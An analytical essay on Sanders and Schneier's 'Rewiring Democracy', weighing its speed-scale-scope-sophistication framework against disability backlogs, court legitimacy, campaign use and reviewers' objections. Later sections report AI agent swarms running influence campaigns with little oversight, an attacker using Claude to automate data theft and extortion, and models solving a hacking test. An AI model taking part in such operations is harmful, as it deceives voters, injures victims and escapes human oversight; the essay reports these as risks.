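Official figures support Sanders's claim that tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for disability benefits. Martin O'Malley, then head of the Social Security Administration, told the Senate in 2024 that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while waiting for a disability decision (*Testimony by Martin O'Malley*). The estimate, by the agency's chief actuary, covers first decisions and two levels of appeal. *Social Security Disability* (2020), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 109,725 deaths among people appealing a denial from fiscal 2008 to 2019, or about 9,000 a year. That count excludes people still waiting for a first decision.

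Neither figure shows that the delay caused the deaths, which GAO cautions may have been unrelated to the applicants' disabilities. Many applicants are seriously ill, and the longer they wait, the more of them die before getting a decision. Even if faster decisions would have saved no lives, they would have gotten money to some of these people while they were alive, which is a good reason to speed up the process.

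Whether AI can speed up disability decisions depends on what causes the delays. Examiners in state offices generally have to collect a year of medical history for each claim. The Social Security Advisory Board's *Medical Evidence Collection in Adult Social Security Disability Claims* (2022) reports that getting the records often takes several requests over a long period, and that low payments to record holders can add to the delay.

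In a hypothetical case, a claim takes 90 days, with 60 spent waiting for medical records and 30 in an examiner's queue. If AI cuts the time in the queue by 80%, to six days, the claim still takes 66 days because most of the delay comes from waiting for records. Cutting that wait by 80% instead would reduce the total to 42 days.

Real queues can be much worse than this. Disability claims in Mississippi took an average of 272 days as of August 2025, according to *A Review of Disability Determination Services* (2025) by Mississippi PEER, a state legislative committee. Examiners had the claims for 124.6 of those days, and much of the rest was spent waiting for an examiner. The committee blamed the delays mainly on the loss of 122 examiners over five years. Faster processing would help a lot, but so would hiring. Even the examiners' 124.6 days include waiting for other people, since a medical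 examination ordered by the office takes 117 days to complete.

The Social Security Administration can also shorten the wait for records without using AI to decide anything. An official quoted in Robles's *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (2026) says that a health data network now gives the agency complete records within seconds or minutes. In June 2026, the agency announced that its backlog of first claims had fallen to 853,000, from a high of nearly 1.3 million in 2024 (Social Security Administration, 2026). The average processing time fell from 229.5 days in fiscal 2024 to 194.7 days so far in fiscal 2026, according to a table the agency sent to Congress. In the announcement, the agency credits operational and technological improvements in general, and doesn't specify how much AI contributed to the shorter waits, if at all. By early November the backlog had grown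 again, by 58,000, according to IBTimes UK's *Social Security Disability Backlog Grew by 58,000* (2026).

Sanders proposes shorter deadlines for agencies' routine decisions, especially where they end up approving a large share of applicants. Agencies could choose between hiring people and using technology to meet the deadlines, so the policy does not depend on AI. This is a sensible way to apply the bottleneck test, because an agency has to find the cause of the delay before it picks a tool.

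### Opaque decisions and human appeals

Fast decisions may still reduce the legitimacy of agencies and courts. Diab asks whether people will remain confident in decisions that an opaque system makes by estimating probabilities, even with legal safeguards. Schneier's talk describes an extreme case in which lawmakers train an AI to recognise reckless driving and then define the offence as whatever the AI flags. The AI couldn't explain its criteria, so no human could understand the law.

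In the replies Diab reports from the book, Schneier and Sanders say AI should be compared with existing bureaucracy, which is often opaque, biased or wrong, rather than with a perfect process. On courts, they follow the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argued in 2019 that people want a convincing and consistent justification based on valid legal criteria, and don't need access to a judge's mental processes. Schneier and Sanders say language models can now write such a justification. They would also have courts tell people when they use AI, make its criteria public, get the parties' consent and let a human review the result.

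The comparison with existing bureaucracy is fair, but average error rates can hide the fact that one faulty system can repeat the same mistake in every case, whereas a thousand clerks make many different ones. The book discusses Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which wrongly sent repayment notices to hundreds of thousands of people.

Diab argues that good written reasons are not enough, and that people see a verdict as legitimate partly because other people reached it using moral and social judgment rather than statistical prediction. Diab may be right, but this is a claim about how the public would react, and the review supports it with legal scholarship rather than surveys.

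Appeal to a human is the most practical of the safeguards, and some governments already require it. In a June 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier praise a 2016 French law that requires the government to notify people when it uses an algorithm to make decisions about them, and lets them appeal to a human reviewer. But an appeal only helps if somebody has time to hear it. In August 2024, the US Social Security Administration had 325,000 disability claims waiting at the first level of appeal, and its commissioner, Martin O'Malley, put the average wait there at 230 days. If AI made the first decision in minutes and just as many people appealed, they would still face that queue.

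### Adoption in 2026

In the June essay, Sanders and Schneier report that the federal government had disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration. For example, the Department of Energy is testing AI to control nuclear reactors, and the Department of Health and Human Services hired Palantir, a data analysis company, to flag grant applications that don't fit the administration's policies. Most entries in the disclosure are only a sentence long.

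Matching these uses to the four S's is an inference, because the essay doesn't do it. Reactor control looks like a case of speed, and screening every grant application looks like a case of scale. Translation is the clearest case of a bottleneck. Border officers use AI when no interpreter is available, and Sanders and Schneier argue that a competent machine translator is better than no communication at all. The 2025 list has 70 translation uses, up from 58 a year earlier. It includes both adopted and planned uses, and doesn't measure whether service has improved.

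Campaigning is another case of scale. Schneier said in the RSA talk that AI would let campaigns of every size engage with voters, run polls and raise money on a scale humans can't match. One candidate for governor of Tokyo used an AI avatar to answer more than 8,000 questions from voters, according to Next Big Idea Club.

In October 2026, Sanders and Schneier reported on Schneier on Security that 523 federal candidates and campaigns had disclosed at least $17 million in spending on AI vendors since 2020. Much of this went to services other than chatbots. A single automated texting service received $4.7 million in the 2022 election cycle, while OpenAI has received about $50,000 since 2024. The total excludes most spending by consultants and outside groups, who don't have to itemise it. Texting millions of voters fits the idea of scale well, though that link is an inference. The spending data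 don't measure whether the messages changed any votes.

Team Mirai, a new Japanese party, uses AI to listen to voters as well as talk to them. Its chatbot has interviewed voters about policy 16,000 times, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with them. Party members have quoted the interviews in legislative hearings and changed the party's platform in response to them. This shows that the interviews affected what the party did, but not that its policies improved or that the people who chose to talk to a chatbot were typical voters. The party has won 12 seats in Japan's parliament, but Sanders and Schneier don't show how much the interviews contributed.

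Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy*, take the idea much further. They imagine an AI that learns a person's political views, asks when it is unsure, and advises them on ballots with hundreds of questions, or even votes on their behalf. They admit that this could weaken people's capacity for democracy, because people form their political views partly by discussing and debating them.

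## Objections to the framework

Most reviewers of *Rewiring Democracy* discussed its overall argument, and only some discussed the four S's. In *Rewiring Democracy Offers a Nuanced Examination of AI's Impact*, a review for The Cascadia Advocate, Ross (2025) calls them "pillars" that can each expand what a government can do. AI could help a government model more complex policies, manage broader sets of data or deliver services faster. "This framing works," Ross writes.

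Ross treats the four S's as a description of capacity, which is what they describe best. Ross also hopes AI will make services "not just faster but fairer", but fairness isn't one of the four, and Sanders and Schneier predict that people may adopt AI where it is less fair. Less favourable reviewers mostly ask whether the extra capacity would leave the public better off.

### Democracy as an information system

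The book starts from the premise that democracy is an information system that turns individual preferences into group decisions and carries them out. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Schneier says this premise is useful for thinking about AI because AI will process information differently, "either better or faster". Diab writes that, on this premise, the four S's matter because they greatly increase the ability to process information. If democracy mainly needs something else, the four S's still describe what AI can do but no longer count as gains for democracy.

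Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, a review of the book for Nature, rejects the premise without mentioning the four S's. She argues that people form their preferences in the process of governing, so a government can't simply collect and count them. Officials who deal with the public also change policy as they carry it out. She says the book's purposes for democracy include majority rule and the peaceful transfer of power, but leave out preventing tyranny and protecting minority rights.

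Suppose 55 of a town's 100 voters want to close the library and 45 want to keep it. An AI could survey everybody in an afternoon and report a majority for closing. If the town instead holds three months of public meetings, and ten of the 55 change their minds after hearing from people who depend on the library, the town keeps it by 55 to 45. The survey would have been accurate, but it would have measured opinions that people were still forming.

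Diab likewise thinks some friction is healthy. A long public debate or a constitutional lawsuit is inefficient, but it can produce compromise and give citizens a place to deal with one another as political equals.

Eubanks overreaches when she writes that the premise assumes disagreements will dissolve once everyone has good data. A system for turning preferences into decisions doesn't require people to agree. Elections are one such system, and people hold them because they disagree.

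Sanders and Schneier have a partial reply to the remaining objections. Sanders told Big Think that they don't regard technology as the solution to every problem. He also supports using AI to help people form opinions together, which would make deliberation part of an information system. He told Jacobsen that some of his colleagues in Massachusetts are testing AI that helps groups agree on policy proposals, and Schneier mentions similar work in Taiwan.

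This reply doesn't cover AI proxies that would vote on people's behalf without consulting them. Eubanks objects that such proxies put outputs ahead of the process that forms political opinions and binds communities. Sanders partly agrees. He told Jacobsen that relying on a proxy for individual decisions is a "slippery slope to outsourcing democracy itself to the machines".

The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. Friction is most likely to be useful while people are still deciding what a law should be. A disabled applicant waiting for an appeal gets no comparable benefit from the delay. Eubanks's separate worry about such decisions is that statistical models work best for typical people and automated systems handle unusual cases badly.

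### Whether the results are better

Lawfare's December 2025 review, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, questions the value of speed and scale. The reviewer accepts that AI can do more, faster, but asks "to what end if the results are not better?" The reviewer also complains that Sanders and Schneier list products without evaluating how well they perform, which is a criticism of the book's evidence rather than the four S's.

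Sometimes a faster result is a better one, as with disability benefits. Sanders and Schneier also treat adequate accuracy as a requirement, so they don't claim that speed can make up for inaccurate work.

The reviewer's question is harder to answer when nobody can tell whether an AI has met that minimum. This would be true of a law that consists of an AI model, like the one in Schneier's reckless driving example. Sanders told Jacobsen that such a model could explain how a rule applies to any future situation "with unlimited precision". But a precise answer can still be wrong, and if the legislators never considered a situation, there is no agreed answer to check the model's against.

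The book could have looked for more records of outcomes, such as whether waiting times fell after an agency adopted AI. Schneier's best defence for the missing evaluations is his general remark to Big Think that whatever people know about AI was wrong three months ago or will be wrong three months from now. A verdict on a particular chatbot would soon be out of date, but records of outcomes would stay useful for much longer.

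The reviewer also finds it revealing that Sanders and Schneier wrote the book without AI. This objection is weaker because, under the bottleneck test, two experienced writers have little reason to use AI when readers are paying for the writers' own judgment.

### Agents, deepfakes and cyberattacks

In *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)*, a review for 3 Quarks Daily, Murray (2025) thinks Sanders and Schneier expect too little of AI. He credits them with a framework for how AI increases speed, scale, scope and sophistication, but says they don't explore what "machine speed and scale might result in". He criticises how their book uses the four S's, but seems to take the dimensions themselves more seriously than its other reviewers do.

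Murray's main example is AI agents, which can take many actions over several hours without supervision. He expects huge numbers of them to operate in public life soon and thinks they could overwhelm existing ways of governing. He finds it short-sighted to assume that campaigns will still send people to knock on doors.

*How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) describes one way this could happen. Older online influence campaigns rely on repetition, rigid scripts and people to schedule posts. A swarm of AI agents could write varied messages, adapt them to people's reactions and keep its story consistent across many accounts, with little human oversight. The paper predicts that swarms would achieve their effects faster and more cheaply than human-run campaigns could.

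Agents might also cause harm that nobody intended. Gideon Lichfield's review for Bloomberg, *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025), opens with an imagined disaster in July 2028. A minor bug hits a major internet provider, and agents at many companies automatically start up servers at other firms, turning the outage into a catastrophe. The four S's are a poor guide to this kind of risk because they compare an AI with a person doing a task and leave out what happens when thousands of AI systems react to one another.

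Murray also wants more on deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). He worries that voters will no longer know whether a politician really said something, though he concedes that deepfakes had done much less damage in elections than some people predicted in 2024. Schneier defended the book's emphasis at an event held by the research institute Data & Society (2025), saying that people who see AI only as misinformation or propaganda won't be able to steer it. That is a good reason to write about the benefits as well, but it doesn't justify saying little about the dangers.

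Murray's third example is cyberattacks on the systems that democracies depend on. Schneier had already done much of what Murray asks on this subject. Two weeks before the book came out, he published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* with Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. They wrote that AI agents need to excel in only one of the four dimensions to be useful, and that the agents will probably excel in all four eventually. In one of their examples, an attacker used Anthropic's Claude to automate a whole operation, including deciding which data to steal and how much money to demand.

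Adkins, Evron and Schneier also concluded from this that organisations can no longer assume, as they long have, that they will have time to fix a flaw after it becomes known. They expected AI to help defenders too, perhaps through networks that find and repair their own flaws, but called all these forecasts speculation. Murray's complaint about cyberattacks is therefore a fair criticism of the book but not of the framework, which Schneier was using elsewhere to make the kind of argument Murray wanted.

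A year later, evidence from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supported part of the forecast. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a clear increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. AI made the attackers faster and more persistent, and cut their costs. But the agency said the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the tools gave a typical attacker "no new capability". It added that basic good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier.

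This is a change in degree. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, had made the same point in early November, when he blamed the growing risk on the scale at which attackers can now find old weaknesses (Martin, in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*). Defenders were using AI to find flaws too, and the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

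The agency's tone changed on 1 December, when it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates AI. Nobody had planted a flaw in the test for them to find. This is compatible with the November finding, which was mostly about the speed and scale that attackers were getting from widely available tools. The December finding is about what the strongest models could do in a test, which is closer to sophistication.

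Even a change in degree for attackers can force defenders to work differently. Martin reports the agency's warning that an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. KBY Technologies reports that the agency wants IT teams to fix flaws within hours and put fewer systems on the internet. A team that installs fixes once a month can't meet that deadline just by working a little faster.

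### Who gains

The four S's describe how AI can increase someone's power, but not whose power it will increase. Sanders, who calls AI a "power magnifying" technology, told Jacobsen that weak and powerful people can both benefit, but that powerful people have many advantages in getting the most from it. The Lawfare reviewer quotes a similar admission from the book, that AI's efficiency "especially benefits those with the most resources".

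Magnification doesn't have to make power more unequal. Suppose a lobbying firm can send legislators 1,000 letters a week and a residents' group can send ten. If AI multiplies both numbers by five, the group still supplies the same share of the letters. If the firm can afford better tools and multiplies its letters by eight while the group multiplies its own by five, the firm's advantage grows from 100 to one to 160 to one. The outcome depends on who has access to good tools, which the four S's leave out.

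Some kinds of power don't depend on tools. Sanders's example is the ruler of Dubai, who has promised to use AI to create a comprehensive plan for legislation and to update it more often than ordinary lawmaking allows. Sanders has no legal authority for AI to magnify, so however good the next version of ChatGPT is, he said, "I can't use it to do that."

His other example is the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group. A president has traditionally needed many layers of officials to carry out a policy. Sanders told Big Think that these layers have protected American democracy from authoritarian impulses, partly because it takes time to push a new policy through them. If AI makes more of the decisions, people at the top get a "central button or lever" for changing policy across the whole bureaucracy. Sanders is close to Eubanks and Diab here,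 because he argues that slow government can be valuable.

Sanders doesn't conclude that people should avoid AI. He says that if one side of a political argument refuses to use it, the other side gains capabilities that the first lacks. He has worked on a project that uses AI to explain the roughly 8,000 bills filed in Massachusetts each year, so that groups without lobbyists can find the ones that affect them. This is a plausible way to spread power, though a lobbying firm could use the same explanations.

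Diab is less hopeful. The book assumes that AI will spread from the bottom up, as the internet did, but he points out that a few companies control the most powerful systems. Schneier and Sanders propose a remedy they call "public AI". A government would build its own models and offer them alongside commercial ones, as a public health insurance plan might compete with private insurers. Private companies would then have to match the public models on price, access and openness. Sanders told Jacobsen that Singapore and Switzerland had already published open models.

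Public AI is one part of a four-part plan, along with resisting harmful uses of AI, using AI responsibly in government and renovating democratic institutions. Diab calls the book's recommendations sensible, but other reviewers doubt that anyone will carry them out. Ross finds some of them more aspirational than achievable, such as overturning *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies and unions spend without limit on elections.

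The Lawfare reviewer doubts that the United States will pass anything like the European Union's AI Act, and finds some of the book's principles too vague, such as the principle that AI should be "widely available". The reviewer notes that 26 million Americans still lack high-speed internet, and asks whether a service that reaches the other 314 million already counts as widely available. Universal availability would be a clearer goal.

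Schneier shares some of this pessimism. When Big Think asked whether there was enough political will to demand responsible AI, he answered "in the U.S., no", and pointed to California and the European Union as places that were at least trying. He also told Jacobsen that powerful people use their power to pass laws that protect that power. This makes his remedies hard to achieve, since the people who would have to approve them often benefit from the present system.

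### Whether AI should do the task

Harvest Prude, who reviewed the book in Christianity Today's *How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy* (2026), wanted more discussion of whether technology should do certain tasks, not only whether it can. The idea of AI replacing some journalism seemed particularly distasteful to Prude, who admits to being biased as a journalist. Prude doesn't mention the four S's, but the objection applies to them because all four describe ability.

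Schneier and Sanders do discuss limits. Sanders told Big Think that citizens should protest when governments use AI to automate inequity. According to Ross, they also call in the book for a human to make the final decision wherever someone has to be accountable. Sinéad Gibney, an Irish member of parliament who reviewed the book favourably for The Irish Times in January 2026, identifies one sentence as its core message: "citizen acceptance and trust in AI matters as much as AI capabilities".

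A lack of public acceptance can stop some uses of AI. Prude retells the book's story of a candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised in 2024 to leave every decision to an AI. The candidate finished fourth with 3% of the vote. But people can accept something wrong, or accept it without realising. Gibney herself notes that much of the public's acceptance of AI is "unwilling or unwitting".

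Schneier's own example of spying shows most clearly why the four S's can't settle what AI should do. He told Big Think that phones and computers already let governments track people without following them, but governments still need people to listen to conversations. AI could do that listening and make mass spying possible. A shortage of listeners is a bottleneck of scale. AI therefore passes the bottleneck test for a government that wants to spy on everyone, yet Schneier calls the same technology "a nightmare" in the hands of an authoritarian.
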